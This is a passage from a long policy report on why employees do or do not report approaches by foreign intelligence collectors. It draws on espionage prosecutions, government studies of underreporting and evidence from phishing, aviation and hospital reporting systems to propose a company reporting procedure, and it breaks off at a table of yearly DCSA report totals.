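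Hiding a foreign contact can become a crime once the government asks about it. According to Green, § 1001 requires that the statement be materially false and made "knowingly and willfully". An engineer who forgets a man she met at a conference doesn't meet that test, but Moinian met it when he wrote that he had no such contacts while taking money from a Chinese contact.

The law on false statements covers matters within federal jurisdiction. A lab researcher who hides a foreign consulting job from her employer ordinarily breaks only company policy or her contract. If FBI agents later ask her about the job and she denies it, she may have committed a felony, even if she never disclosed a secret.

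It is hard to tell how much prison time a lie adds. Mallory's five years for lying ran alongside his 20 years for conspiracy, so they didn't lengthen his sentence. Stars and Stripes (2022) reported that officials didn't specify how much of Moinian's 20 months, if any, was for the false statements. Claiborne's 40 months are the clearest indication of how much prison time concealment can bring, though the judge also knew that she had handed over documents.

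Passing information is a crime regardless of any reporting rule. Wei would have been just as guilty of espionage if the Navy had never asked sailors to report anything. A person who reports an approach can still be guilty of what he did before or after the report, as Mallory was.

### Why court cases give a distorted picture

Court records leave out most of the people whom foreign collectors approach, so these cases don't show that reporting usually turns out well or that staying silent usually leads to prison. If an engineer reports a strange LinkedIn message and stops replying, there is probably nobody to arrest, because the sender is abroad. Kriuchkov's case became public because he flew to the United States and made his offer in person. Even then, the judge agreed not to name Tesla in court.

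The known cases also leave out people who accepted an offer and were never caught. Kriuchkov told the Tesla employee that his group had used an insider at each of its earlier targets, and that one of these insiders still worked for the company it had targeted three and a half years later. He was trying to reassure a nervous recruit, so this is weak evidence. If it was true, though, that insider's role would not appear in court records.

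An invented example shows how much court records could distort the picture. Suppose foreign collectors approach 1,000 employees. Of these, 700 ignore the message and tell nobody, 280 report it, and 20 start selling information. Investigators catch five of the 20, and one of the 280 reports leads to a public arrest. Anyone reading the court records would find six cases, five of them about people who sold information, even though only 2% of the employees did so and 70% ignored the message. An employer can't learn the real proportions from the cases.

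These cases also can't show how much difference reporting made, because the people who reported may already have been different from the people who didn't. Mallory was short of money and already knew how to run secret meetings. The Tesla employee promptly told his company's security office and, by the FBI's account, cooperated with agents out of patriotism and a sense of obligation to the company. Tesla's reporting procedure gave him somewhere to take the information, but he might have refused the bribe even without it.

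The cases do show that a reporting duty won't stop someone who has decided to cooperate with a foreign service. Claiborne had a duty to report and knew the men were spies. Moinian lied on a government form, then lied again less than three years later. Better training in spotting spies wouldn't have stopped Mallory either, since he told the FBI that his own experience made spies' methods easy to recognize.

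### What a reporting rule can still do

A reporting rule is most useful to people who haven't made up their minds or don't yet understand what is happening. About ten weeks passed between Mallory's first video call with Yang and the first classified document he sent. If he had gone to the FBI right after the call, he could have described an odd conversation without admitting any wrongdoing. After the March trip he would have had to explain $10,000 and nine unclassified pages, which would have been harder but still possible, and by 12 May a complete report would have meant confessing to espionage.

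With each step, an employee has more to lose by reporting. An employer therefore has a strong reason to ask for reports at the first odd question or unexplained payment, when the employee can still tell the whole truth without ruining herself. If a rule required reports only of proven espionage, the reports would come when employees have the most reason to lie.

Reports from colleagues also mattered in Mallory's case. At least two former CIA colleagues found his requests suspect and promptly told their superiors, Courthouse News reported. To them, Mallory was himself a suspicious contact, a man without a clearance who was asking for introductions at the agency. A duty to report only foreign strangers would not have covered him. One of the former colleagues he had approached in March later arranged the CIA meeting of 12 May, which led to the FBI interview at which his messages appeared.

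But colleagues can report only what they see. Claiborne confided in a co-conspirator, who had their own reasons to keep quiet. Most of the warning signs were in bank transfers and family travel, which few people in an office would know about. An employer shouldn't expect many reports from colleagues when the recruit is careful.

Finally, asking a clear question about foreign contacts can make it possible to prove that someone concealed them. To prove espionage against Mallory, the government had to hold sealed hearings and call witnesses to explain why his documents were classified. Jurors had to read some evidence that the public in the courtroom couldn't see. A false answer on a form can be much simpler to prove. In Moinian's case, prosecutors needed to show that he had foreign contacts and knew about them when he denied having any. They could do that without showing a jury secret information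 about aircraft, so they could charge him over his answers first and add the more serious offense later.

A private company can't make a false answer on its own questionnaire a federal crime, but it can fire an employee for the lie, or cut off his access to sensitive files, without first proving that he stole anything. To do that with someone in Ding's position, the company would have to ask specifically about outside work and then check the answer, because an employee secretly working for two other companies will probably deny it.

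## Why do employees report an approach or keep quiet?

Loyal employees often keep quiet about things they should report. In US government studies, the main reasons people gave were that they weren't sure what counted as serious and didn't know what the security office would do with a report. But most of those studies were about reporting colleagues, and only some of these reasons apply to an employee approached by a stranger.

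### Five steps to a report

Suppose the radar engineer from the invented consulting case has just received the $1,500 questionnaire. Before her security office hears about it, she has to:

1. notice that something about it is odd,
2. judge it worth reporting,
3. know where to report it,
4. expect fair treatment if she does, and
5. actually make the call.

An employee can drop out at any of these five steps. If four in five employees got through each one (an invented figure), only about a third would report. If everyone got through one step and four in five still got through each of the others, 41% would report. A company that spends its whole budget teaching staff to recognize spies may therefore see reporting rise less than it expects.

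Most of the evidence comes from the Defense Personnel Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a Pentagon research group. Its main study, *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern* (Wood and Marshall-Mies, 2003), examined why cleared staff so rarely report worrying behavior by the people they work with. The researchers interviewed 45 security and other managers at 20 federal agencies. They also held six focus groups at two military installations and an intelligence agency, with 20 supervisors and 19 other employees in all.

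Each site's security contact chose whom to invite, so the participants may have had a higher opinion of security officers than most employees do. The researchers also couldn't check the participants' explanations for why reports were rare against actual reports, because none of the 20 agencies kept data on how well its reporting channels worked.

### Noticing the approach and judging it serious

Briefings seem to do reasonably well at teaching employees to recognize an approach. PERSEREC's *Foreign Intelligence Threat Awareness Programs* (1998) reviewed briefings at 31 agencies and surveyed 1,401 people who had just attended one. Audiences almost always said they had learned to recognize signs of foreign intelligence interest. Their answers are weak evidence that they would recognize a patient collector six months later. The review also found that many of the videos and brochures lacked clear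 instructions on how and when to report, or an explanation of why employees should.

Employees may not report something odd if they can think of an innocent explanation. Wood and Marshall-Mies describe Jerry Whitworth, a Navy spy whose colleagues saw him copying a sensitive communications line without authorization and knew that he took classified papers home. They assumed he was keeping up with his work, and none of them reported him before his arrest. The radar engineer could explain away her questionnaire just as easily, since investors do ask about suppliers.

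Focus group participants distinguished sharply between clear threats and everything else. One supervisor said of clear threats that "there is no one in this room who wouldn't report", but was much less sure about personal problems such as drinking or a failing marriage. The rules required participants to report these problems too, but many couldn't see what they had to do with espionage. One employee said of the whole system that "it is all just confusing".

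A larger survey fits what they said. In 1992 the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, asked 13,432 of them anonymously about wrongdoing they had seen at work. According to Wood and Marshall-Mies, 35% of those who saw someone use an official position for personal benefit reported it, compared with 78% of those who saw someone take a bribe. Only 23 people had seen a bribe, so the 78% is rough. A bribe is also both more serious than most favors and harder to misread, so it is unclear why people reported bribes more often.

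PERSEREC responded by trying to reduce the judgment that reporting requires. For *Reporting of Counterintelligence and Security Indicators by Supervisors and Coworkers* (2005), Wood, Crawford and Lang compared the government's overlapping reporting policies, gathered explanations for underreporting from security managers and focus groups, and then drew up a short list of behaviors that people should report. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Personnel Security for Industry & Academia* still offers a guide based on this approach. It warns that judgment calls often lead to indecision or no report at all, and describes the listed behaviors as serious ones that "require little or no speculation".

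A list like that helps employees report colleagues who carry secret papers out of the building, but it is poorly suited to early approaches, because nobody could judge the first email to the radar engineer without speculating. A company could still avoid much of the guesswork by listing facts an employee can see, such as a client who remains unnamed after she asks who it is.

### Where to report, and what happens next

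Some of the employees in the 2003 focus groups didn't know that their security manager existed. Others saw their supervisor only once a year. They disagreed about which of the two to tell, and several said it came down to whom they trusted. (How an employer should design the channel is a separate problem.)

Employees and supervisors worried more about what would follow a report. One employee said that "you don't know the agenda of the person you are reporting the behavior to". Supervisors feared losing control of a case once the security office had it, and one joked that with Security "it's the death penalty". Another supervisor had forced herself to tell an investigator that a woman at work shouldn't hold a clearance. The investigator's office dismissed the concern, and the woman had a breakdown soon afterwards. The supervisor said she would think two or three times before speaking up again.

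So people feared that the security office would overreact and also that it would do nothing. Employees who had kept quiet in the 1992 survey had similar fears, and their reasons included fear of reprisal and a belief that nothing would come of a report. Of those who did report, two in five said they had suffered retaliation or been threatened with it. That figure is about whistleblowers, who often accuse people with power over them, whereas a stranger on LinkedIn can't block an employee's promotion.

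The survey also found that half of those who saw wrongdoing in 1992 reported it, up from 30% in 1983. The survey report suggests that a 1989 law protecting federal whistleblowers might be part of the reason, although some agencies had also begun encouraging staff to identify problems during the same decade.

People who intend to report may still fail at the last step, acting. In an opinion study that Wood and Marshall-Mies summarize, four-fifths of respondents said they would report a coworker who broke security rules, though half of those would first ask the person to stop. When investigators questioned coworkers during routine rechecks of clearance holders, the coworkers provided relevant information in only 1–3% of cases. Most of them may have had nothing to tell, so the gap doesn't measure how many people kept quiet.

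Pentagon records provide a better measure for some serious events. *Personnel Security Underreporting* (Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2019) took five sets of these records and checked whether each event also appeared as an incident in the clearance database of the time. Most did not, including 91–98% of positive military drug tests, 82–92% of sexual assaults and 66–73% of criminal investigations.

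Someone in the government had already recorded every event, so these gaps can't be explained by employees failing to notice something or being reluctant to inform on friends. Commanders and security managers evidently often fail to pass on incidents already on record. Some incidents may also only appear to be missing, because an official filed them too late or under the wrong heading for the researchers to match them.

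The exercise would be hard to repeat for foreign approaches. Dickerhoof and colleagues note that it would be difficult to identify someone who hadn't reported blackmail unless a later investigation uncovered it. A drug test leaves a laboratory record whether or not anyone reports it, but the radar engineer's employer would have no record of a phone call to her home unless she reported it.

### Reporting a stranger and reporting a colleague

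Wood and Marshall-Mies drew on two literature reviews that reached different conclusions about how much reporting could increase. Robert Giacalone, who reviewed research on whistleblowing and related subjects, expected reporting to stay low but thought clearer rules and better training could raise it slightly. Theodore Sarbin argued that people learn from childhood not to inform on their friends, and that appeals to national security are unlikely to overcome this.

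Sarbin's argument mostly doesn't apply when the person to report is an unknown recruiter. The radar engineer owes the recruiter no loyalty, and her coworkers won't call her a snitch. Reporting is hard for her because she also has to report on herself, by describing what she said and what she was paid.

| Obstacle to reporting a colleague | Does it also apply to an approach to oneself? |
|---|---|
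| The rules are unclear | Yes, and probably more so, because early approaches look harmless |
| People don't know whom to tell or never hear back | Yes |
| Informing on a friend feels wrong | Only if a friend made or passed on the approach |
| A report may ruin someone's career | Yes, but the career is her own |
| The person may retaliate | Less likely, unless he has compromising material |

The third row matters more than it may seem because skilled collectors try to become friends. If the parent at the playground has spent three months arranging playdates, the OpenAI employee in that training scenario would be about as reluctant to report them as to report a colleague. Giacalone also found that people are less willing to report someone they depend on. An employee could plausibly feel the same reluctance about a consulting client whose payments have started to cover the mortgage.

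People seem to report on themselves more than on each other. Managers interviewed by Wood and Marshall-Mies said self-reports were the most common kind, though still few, and reports from coworkers were very rare. In 864 cases in which the government revoked a clearance, the clearance holders themselves supplied 16–19% of the damaging information and coworkers about 1% or less. But this information was about debts, drug use and other problems, and some of it may have come out in answers to an investigator, so it doesn't show how many people volunteer that a stranger has contacted them.

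Phishing means sending a deceptive email to steal passwords or get into a network. It is a closer comparison in one respect, because the employee is again reporting an outsider who approached her. In *Why do users not report spear phishing emails?* (2020), Kwak, Lee and colleagues asked why people rarely report spear phishing, which is phishing aimed at a particular person, even though training programs encourage reporting and most anti-phishing software makes it easy. They examined whether reporting depends on how confident people are in dealing with phishing and what bad results they expect from reporting it.

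Effort alone probably doesn't explain this silence, because pressing a button takes almost none. A person may delete the email and assume that the filter, or somebody else, will deal with it. Four years later, Burda, Allodi and colleagues (2024), in *'Protect and Fight Back'*, still described the use of phishing reports as limited and said that people's motives were not yet clear.

Findings on phishing probably apply fairly well to the first unsolicited message an employee receives, but less well to anything after she has started answering questions. Phishing emails are so common that receiving one doesn't reflect on the employee, and reporting one seldom raises the question of whether she can be trusted, whereas a paid relationship with a consultant does.

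### A worked example

The following example is illustrative and its numbers are invented. Suppose an employee reports an approach if

p × b > s + e

Here p is how likely she thinks it is that the approach is hostile, and b is how much she values reporting a hostile approach. s is the expected harm to her from coming under suspicion herself, and e is the effort of reporting. The units are arbitrary, since only the comparison matters.

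If p = 0.05, b = 100 and e = 1, the left side is 5. When s = 6, the burden of reporting is 7, so she stays silent. When s = 1.2, the burden is 2.2, so she reports. Her decision changes at s = 4, where the burden equals 5.

Two employees with these values of s agree that the chance of a hostile approach is 5%, and they care equally about stopping it. The one who stays silent is no less vigilant or loyal than the one who reports. She would report if a briefing raised her estimate above 7%, or if something cut her fear of suspicion by slightly more than a third.

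Her decision depends heavily on b, the value of a report *to her*. Her report mostly benefits her employer and colleagues, but any suspicion falls on her alone. If she feels only a fifth of that benefit (b = 20), the left side drops to 1 and she won't report even at s = 1.2. Telling her afterwards what her report achieved might raise b, but focus group participants complained that they were almost never told.

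Employees don't actually do this calculation, and some report out of a sense of duty, whatever the consequences for themselves. The example still helps work out why one employee might report an approach that another would keep quiet about.

### Why one person has more to fear than another

The value of s is the chance that a report leads to an inquiry into the employee, multiplied by what she would lose. Suppose two researchers both put the chance at 2%. The first is a citizen with no clearance, and an inquiry would mean an unpleasant month for her, a loss of 60. Her s is 1.2, and she reports. The second is in the country on a work visa. If she loses her job, she may have to leave and take her children out of school, so she puts her loss at 300. Her s is 6, and she doesn't report. The company could treat both researchers the same way and still receive a report only from the citizen.

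A clearance has a similar effect because many jobs depend on it. One supervisor told Wood and Marshall-Mies that employees were afraid of Security and of losing their clearances. The fear has some basis, because the officer who receives reports of approaches also belongs to the program that looks for insider threats. Managers in the study also believed that the government's zero-tolerance policy discouraged people from reporting on themselves.

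Foreign-born employees may have a higher s for another reason. They may think an inquiry is more likely if *they* make the report, because a security officer who hears that a Chinese researcher has been talking to a Chinese recruiter might investigate the researcher first. HSToday, a trade publication, reports that Xiaoxing Xi, a Chinese-born physicist who came under suspicion, was left with no savings, enormous legal bills and a damaged reputation, although the authorities dropped all charges. His case shows how large the loss can be but not how likely it is, and he hadn't gone to a security office to report an approach.

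The same article argues that when people have no standard for telling threats from non-threats, their preconceptions can determine whom they focus on. If that is right, vague rules hurt foreign-born employees both by making it harder to know what to report and by leaving more room for a security officer's prejudice once someone reports.

This bias would be harmful to an employer. Some governments may pressure their citizens abroad, as ODNI has warned about China and Iran, so employees with family in those countries may have the most important approaches to report. Employees who expect pressure might also assign a higher p to a strange contact, which would make them more likely to report it. At p = 0.08, the researcher on a visa would report despite her fear, since 8 is more than 7. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger. Surveys of foreign-born scientists at American universities offer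 some evidence about these fears, though they concern disclosing research ties.

Embarrassment also adds to s, even if no inquiry follows. If the citizen with s = 1.2 has to admit that a flattering message fooled her, that might add 3. Her s is then 4.2, just above the limit, so she deletes the message. Senior people may feel more embarrassed, particularly if they have given the security talk themselves.

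In *I didn't click*, Pilavakis, Jenkins and colleagues analyzed a random sample of 270 phishing tickets that people had sent to a help desk over nine months. People might say "I didn't click" to make clear that they did nothing wrong. But the tickets can't measure how often embarrassment keeps people from reporting, because anyone too embarrassed to contact the help desk didn't create a ticket.

### After the first innocent reply

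The radar engineer had little reason to be afraid when the first email arrived. With p = 0.05 and s = 1.2, she would have reported it if the idea had occurred to her. By the time the questionnaire comes, she thinks there is a 30% chance that the client is hostile, which raises the left side to 30. But she has taken $800 and discussed cooling methods on the phone, and she isn't sure everything she said was public. If s has risen to 35, the right side is 36 and she stays silent, even though she now thinks the client is six times as likely to be hostile as she did at first.

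Delay also discourages the employee from reporting, because a security officer will ask why she waited, and that gets harder to explain every week. She may also prefer to keep believing that the client is genuine, since that would mean she has done nothing wrong. Kevin Mallory's partial report to the CIA and FBI partly fits this pattern, though he had gone much further than an innocent reply.

A company can reduce this jump in s by promising in advance that it won't punish someone for an innocent reply or for accepting a small fee if she reports as soon as the questions change. Managers at about a third of the sites in the 2003 study wanted the government to emphasize help and early intervention. Wood and Marshall-Mies suggested that this might include a "safe harbor" for people who report on themselves. A cleared contractor could offer only a limited safe harbor, because it must report a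 compromise of classified information. A private lab with no classified work would be freer to keep such a promise.

### What a duty to report changes

The inequality so far leaves out the risk of keeping quiet. Suppose the researcher on a visa believes there is a 1% chance that the company will later find out about the approach, and that she would then lose the same 300 for having kept quiet. This raises the left side by 3, from 5 to 8, so she reports even with s = 6.

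A duty to report works partly by making it riskier to keep quiet. It has less effect when the contact is unlikely to be discovered, as when the messages go to a private phone. In Wood and Marshall-Mies, managers noted that employees often self-report just before a periodic recheck of their clearance. They probably expect an investigator to ask, though the recheck may simply remind them. Experts in a later PERSEREC study (2019) thought that supervisors and others faced too little accountability for failing to report security concerns, and suggested that this contributed to underreporting.

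Penalties can also backfire. An employee who is already a month late has to admit the delay when she reports, so a harsher penalty for lateness increases what she stands to lose by reporting as well as by staying silent. If she thinks discovery is unlikely, the harsher penalty gives her another reason to keep quiet. Employers would be safer keeping heavy penalties for people who lie when asked and going easy on those who report late but tell the whole story.

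Employees report ordinary foreign contacts almost entirely because a rule gives them a duty to. If the engineer in Munich puts the chance that her Austrian hiking friend is a spy at one in a thousand, p × b is only 0.1, which is less than the effort of filling in a form. Without a duty to report, she would have no reason to mention the friendship even if she had nothing to fear. An employer that wants these reports therefore has to state exactly which relationships it means. For suspicious approaches, it can also appeal to employees' own sense of danger.

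### What has been measured

The studies support some parts of this account much better than others.

| Effect | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| People report clear, serious wrongdoing more often | 1992 survey of federal employees | Measured, but for wrongdoing at work |
| People who report suffer or face retaliation | Same survey | Measured from their own accounts, for whistleblowers |
| Officials fail to pass on known events | Dickerhoof and colleagues | Measured, but not the reasons |
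| Unclear rules and distrust of security offices keep people silent | Wood and Marshall-Mies | Described by participants, not measured |
| Fear for one's own clearance keeps people silent | Wood and Marshall-Mies | Described by a supervisor, not measured |
| Embarrassment keeps people silent | Reasoning from the example | Plausible |
| An innocent first reply delays a report | Mallory's case fits in part | Plausible |
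| Visa holders and other foreign-born staff expect a higher cost | Xi's case shows a possible loss | Plausible |

An employer could test whether fear of suspicion keeps its own staff from reporting. It could send harmless mock consulting offers to a random sample of employees, after promising half of them in writing that an early, honest report would never count against them. If that half reported more often, fear of suspicion was probably part of what kept the others silent. The employer should tell everyone beforehand that such tests happen, and should record only how many people in each group reported, because an employee who thinks the security office is trying to trap her will expect worse treatment when a real approach comes.

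## What kind of reporting channel do people use?

People use a channel when reporting takes little effort or protects them from a penalty they fear. American aviation workers send NASA more than 10,000 safety reports in a typical month, and reporting an honest mistake can spare them a fine. At one large company, employees kept using a button for reporting suspicious emails throughout a 15-month study. Neither channel was designed for reporting approaches by spies, so a company can copy only parts of them.

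| | Aviation reports to NASA | Phishing button | Cleared contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a person reports | Form, about 30 minutes | One button in the email program | Tells the FSO |
| Who receives it | NASA, which can't punish pilots | The company's IT department | The FSO, then DCSA and sometimes the FBI |
| Protection | NASA removes names, and the regulator waives some penalties | The company told researchers it wouldn't use the data to assess staff | Prompt reporting counts in the employee's favor |
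| What comes back | A dated receipt, public alerts and a newsletter | For half the staff, a verdict on every report | Often nothing |

### How pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake there and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

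The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted pilots to report such near misses. But it also punishes pilots who break its rules, and it recognized that this would discourage them from trusting the program, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains. So it asked NASA to receive the reports, which NASA has done through its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976.

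According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one may phone the pilot for details. NASA then date-stamps the part of the form with her name and returns it to her as proof of filing. It keeps no copy of that part, removes anything else that could identify her, and finally destroys the original.

The rules on penalties are in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), an advisory circular. The FAA won't use the pilot's report against her. If it learns of her violation in some other way, it can still find that she broke the rules, but it won't fine her or suspend her license as long as:

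- the violation was inadvertent,
- it didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence,
- the FAA hasn't found her in violation in the previous five years, and
- she can prove that she filed within ten days of the violation, or of the date when she became aware of it or should have.

Reports of crimes and accidents aren't confidential either. NASA forwards them with the names still on them, sending crime reports to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accident reports to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board.

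The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 106,087 in all of 2023. By April 2026 the monthly figure generally exceeded 10,000, although February's was 8,846, and the total since 1976 had passed 2.3 million. Most of these reports reach NASA through an employer. NASA's *Supporting Statement* for renewing approval of its forms estimates about 126,000 ASRS reports a year, of which airlines forward 107,100, or about 85%, from their own reporting systems. People send the rest to NASA directly.

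NASA expects "a significant loss of safety data" if reporters lose their protections. That is plausible, but NASA runs the system and doesn't compare it with an unprotected one. In 2021 the FAA said that there had never been a breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

NASA doesn't tell pilots what their individual reports achieved, but it publishes a newsletter and a searchable database, and alerts whoever can fix a hazard. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint and enlarge a marking that pilots could miss in bad weather.

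### Why an espionage report needs a name

Investigators of an espionage approach usually need to know which employee the stranger contacted, whereas an airport can repaint a marking without knowing who complained about it. The investigators have to read the messages, find out what the employee has already said and tell her whether to keep replying. In the Tesla case, FBI agents could record the next meeting only because they knew which employee Egor Kriuchkov had approached. They had less than four days to arrange the recording, so a channel in which reports wait five working days to be read could have been too slow.

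Under NASA's rules, a report of an offer to pay for stolen secrets would not stay anonymous. Such an offer may be a crime, and NASA forwards reports of crimes with the reporter's name.

Hospitals have a similar problem. *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians*, a survey of surgeons, notes that keeping a reporter anonymous can become difficult once someone investigates the event. An employer would do better to promise confidentiality, which it can deliver, instead of anonymity. It could do this by naming the few security staff who will see a report and saying when they would call the FBI.

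### The phishing button

In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) tested a much quicker channel, a button in the email program that let employees report anything suspicious. They studied 14,733 employees of a large logistics, finance and transport company. From July 2019 to October 2020, the company sent each of them eight fake phishing emails.

Reports came in quickly. About 10% of the reports on fake emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30–40% within half an hour. The researchers estimated that if 100 people at a company received the same phishing email, one of them would very probably report it within five minutes. They had to estimate this because the test emails went out at random times rather than all at once.

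The reports were 68% accurate, or 79% if reports of spam count as correct, but most of the correct reports were of the company's own test emails. Of the 7,191 reported emails that weren't tests, 3,531 were harmless and 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters, so at most 18% were real threats. The company could handle this many false alarms because software sorted the reports, leaving staff about 1.5 emails a day to check by hand. A lab couldn't automate as much of the work, because software can check a suspicious link more easily than it can judge a consultant's motives.

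Reporting also stayed steady over the 15 months. But about 71% of participants never reported anything, and the company received reports on only about 9% of the fake emails. That is enough to catch a mass mailing, where one report can protect everyone, but a recruiter's message to a single researcher would usually go unreported. Employees who used computers for varied office work reported 22% of the fake emails they received. Lab staff may be more like them, though the researchers weren't sure that their results would apply to software companies.

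Only 6% of people who fell for a fake email and got no training page telling them so reported it immediately, though many of the others probably never noticed. Of those who did report, about 96% ticked a box on the form to say they had opened the link or attachment. People who come forward may therefore be quite willing to admit a mistake if the form makes it easy.

The study can't show how many reports the button added, because everyone had it. Its analysis would also make feedback look more effective than it was. The company told half the participants the result of every report, and told the others only when they had reported a harmless email. Lain and colleagues found that people who were told they had reported correctly went on to report more. But the group without this feedback included people who had been offered it and had reported only harmless emails. Frequent reporters were more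 likely to stay in the feedback group, because they were more likely to be right at least once.

More recent studies suggest that reporting is still uncommon. *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company*, which ran in the winter of 2022–23, found a reporting rate of 11% in the first test at a company that had done almost no phishing training. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analyzed tests that ended in February 2020, in which 19,341 university staff reported 5.6% of the emails. Staff who had reported one test email reported the next 43% of the time, compared with 4% for everyone else. This could mean that reporting becomes a habit, or just that some people are more conscientious.

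Offering a reward doesn't seem to increase reporting. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment with 4,554 employees of a Swiss company in 2021. They offered some employees a box of chocolate for correctly reporting a phishing email, but this group reported no more than the others. It wasn't a strong test, because few of the employees they interviewed remembered the offer. But almost all the interviewees said that a reward wouldn't influence them, and one saw no need "to reward people for doing the right thing".

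### Fear, effort and missing feedback in hospitals

Hospital staff often have to report their own errors, so they have more to fear than someone who forwards an email. *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting*, a review of 110 articles, counted 748 mentions of things that discourage reporting. Fear of the consequences was the most common, with 161 mentions, followed by the reporting process, with 110. These counts partly reflect what researchers chose to ask about.

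*Nationwide survey on Japanese residents' experience with and barriers to incident reporting* ranks the barriers differently. Of about 5,800 trainee doctors, 45% cited the time a report takes, 32% didn't know what they should report, and only 6% feared punishment. Among those who had never filed a report, 29% didn't know how to, compared with 6% of those who had. Clear instructions on where to report might have helped more of them than a promise not to punish them.

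Fear seems to matter more when people report something that happened to them. *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* asked 232 nurses why they hadn't reported their own contact with patients' blood or other fluids. About 45% strongly feared that others would blame them or think them careless, and 42% feared for their appraisal, contract or promotion. But when asked for their main reason, slightly more nurses chose a long or complicated process (14%) than fear of blame (12.5%). An employee who has replied to a fake consultant is in a fairly similar position, because she also has to report something that might make her look careless.

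More than half of these nurses said that a no-blame policy, confidentiality, a promise to keep reports out of appraisals, or news of the outcome would help them. People don't always do what they say in surveys, but there is a little evidence from practice. According to *Factors that influence the recognition, reporting and resolution of incidents*, reporting rose at two Australian hospitals that trained staff, offered several ways to report, changed how they handled reports and gave better feedback. The hospitals made all these changes together, so nobody can tell which one worked.

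Asking for better reports can also make reporting slower. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* describes a small pilot that tried, among other things, to tell nurses what improvements followed from their reports, which they hadn't known before. The time per report rose from 10 to 15.5 minutes.

### A procedure for reporting approaches

A company could combine these lessons in the following procedure. In the last column, "tested" means a field study examined the idea, though with phishing or hospital errors instead of spies. "Borrowed" means another field uses the idea or workers in that field ask for it, but there is no separate proof that it increases reporting. "Untested" means the case for the idea here rests on reasoning alone.

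| Element | What the company does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One contact point | Gives everyone the same security team to contact | Borrowed from phishing |
| Two-minute first report | Asks three questions and gets the details later | Tested on phishing, but not against a longer form |
| Same-day acknowledgement | Has a person reply and say what to do next | Untested; aviation gives a dated receipt |
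| Protection for truthful reports | Doesn't punish honest mistakes | Borrowed from aviation |
| Protection for late reports | Doesn't punish the delay either | Untested |
| Limit for deliberate wrongdoing | States in advance what the promise excludes | Borrowed from aviation |
| Separation from performance management | Keeps reports out of appraisals and personnel files | Borrowed from hospitals |
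| Feedback | Tells the employee what her report led to | Tested, but with weak evidence |

The three questions could be who contacted the employee and how, what they wanted, and whether the employee has replied, accepted anything or told them anything. The last serves the same purpose as the tick box on the phishing form. The form has to be short because an employee with one odd LinkedIn message gains nothing by reporting it, whereas pilots will spend half an hour on a report that may save their license.

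A single contact point can have more than one way to reach it. The Australian hospitals offered several, and a company can let staff use chat, email or phone as long as every report goes to the same team.

The company should put its promise in writing before anyone needs it. It could read:

> If you tell us the truth about an approach before we ask about it, we won't discipline you for replying, accepting a small fee, revealing something by mistake or waiting to tell us. This doesn't cover knowingly giving away company secrets or hiding part of what happened. We can't make promises for the police or immigration authorities.

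Having no deadline is more generous than the FAA's rule, under which a pilot who files after ten days loses the waiver. The limit gives pilots a reason to hurry, but an employee may need weeks to realize that a client isn't genuine, and by then she probably knows more about him than anyone else at the company. Without a deadline, though, some people will put off reporting.

The promise also has to cover her job, which the FAA's waiver doesn't. NASA's similar system for railroads may be a better model. NASA's *Supporting Statement* lists protection from "employment action" among the benefits of the two systems. That protection must come from the agreements with railroads, since the FAA circular mentions only fines and licenses. A cleared contractor couldn't promise as much, because it has its own duties to report to the government.

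There is some evidence for involving managers. In the 2021 experiment, Lain and colleagues also emailed warnings to employees who had failed a phishing test, copying their managers. Of those who failed at least one test, 14% of the warned group failed two, compared with 24% of the group that got neither warnings nor training. This shows that warnings made people more careful, but not that they made people more willing to admit a mistake. When an employee reports an approach, the security team should tell her manager only what he needs to know. The team may have to restrict her access while it looks into the report, and it should explain to her that this is a precaution.

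Feedback can be brief. An employee who was hoping to do some consulting benefits from hearing "the firm is real, go ahead," and one who hears "we've warned your team" learns that her report achieved something. If the FBI is investigating, the company may be able to say only that it has passed on the information.

### Can an offender use the protection?

Critics could object that a guilty employee would use such a promise to get ahead of an investigation. For example, an employee who has sold documents might hear that the security team is asking questions and report a half-true version of the approach that evening. Kevin Mallory's prosecutors believed he had gone to the CIA to prepare this kind of excuse.

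The FAA's rules do allow something similar for honest mistakes. A pilot who knows that a controller saw her at the wrong altitude can file a report that night and avoid a suspension. But the FAA still finds that she committed a violation, which rules out another waiver for five years.

A company can protect itself better by copying only part of the FAA's policy. The FAA promises to waive penalties and not to use the report against the pilot. A company should promise only to waive penalties, so that its investigators can still check the employee's account and act on what they find. The man who sold documents then gains nothing by reporting first, because the promise never covered deliberate disclosure. If he hides part of the story, he loses any protection for lesser mistakes. He has also given investigators an account to compare with his messages and bank records, as Mallory did.

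Some employees will still escape discipline by lying. An employee who knew that a test result was secret can claim she thought it was public, and the security team may be unable to prove otherwise. The company then can't reprimand her, but it learns about the approach, which is usually more useful. If the information was very sensitive, though, the company may move her to other work as a precaution, and her colleagues may well see that as punishment for reporting.

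## Does a high number of reports mean a healthy security program?

A high number of reports doesn't by itself show that a security program is healthy. Employees may be alert and trust their security office, but foreign collectors may also be approaching them unusually often, or a manager may have told everyone to report spam. National totals are just as hard to interpret, including the drop of almost a third in contractors' reports to DCSA from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2025.

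### The yearly totals

The last column of the table is the yield, the number of incidents DCSA judged to be real attempts divided by the number of reports it received.

| Fiscal year | Reports received | Judged to be real attempts | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Nearly 50,000 | 6,026 | About 12% |
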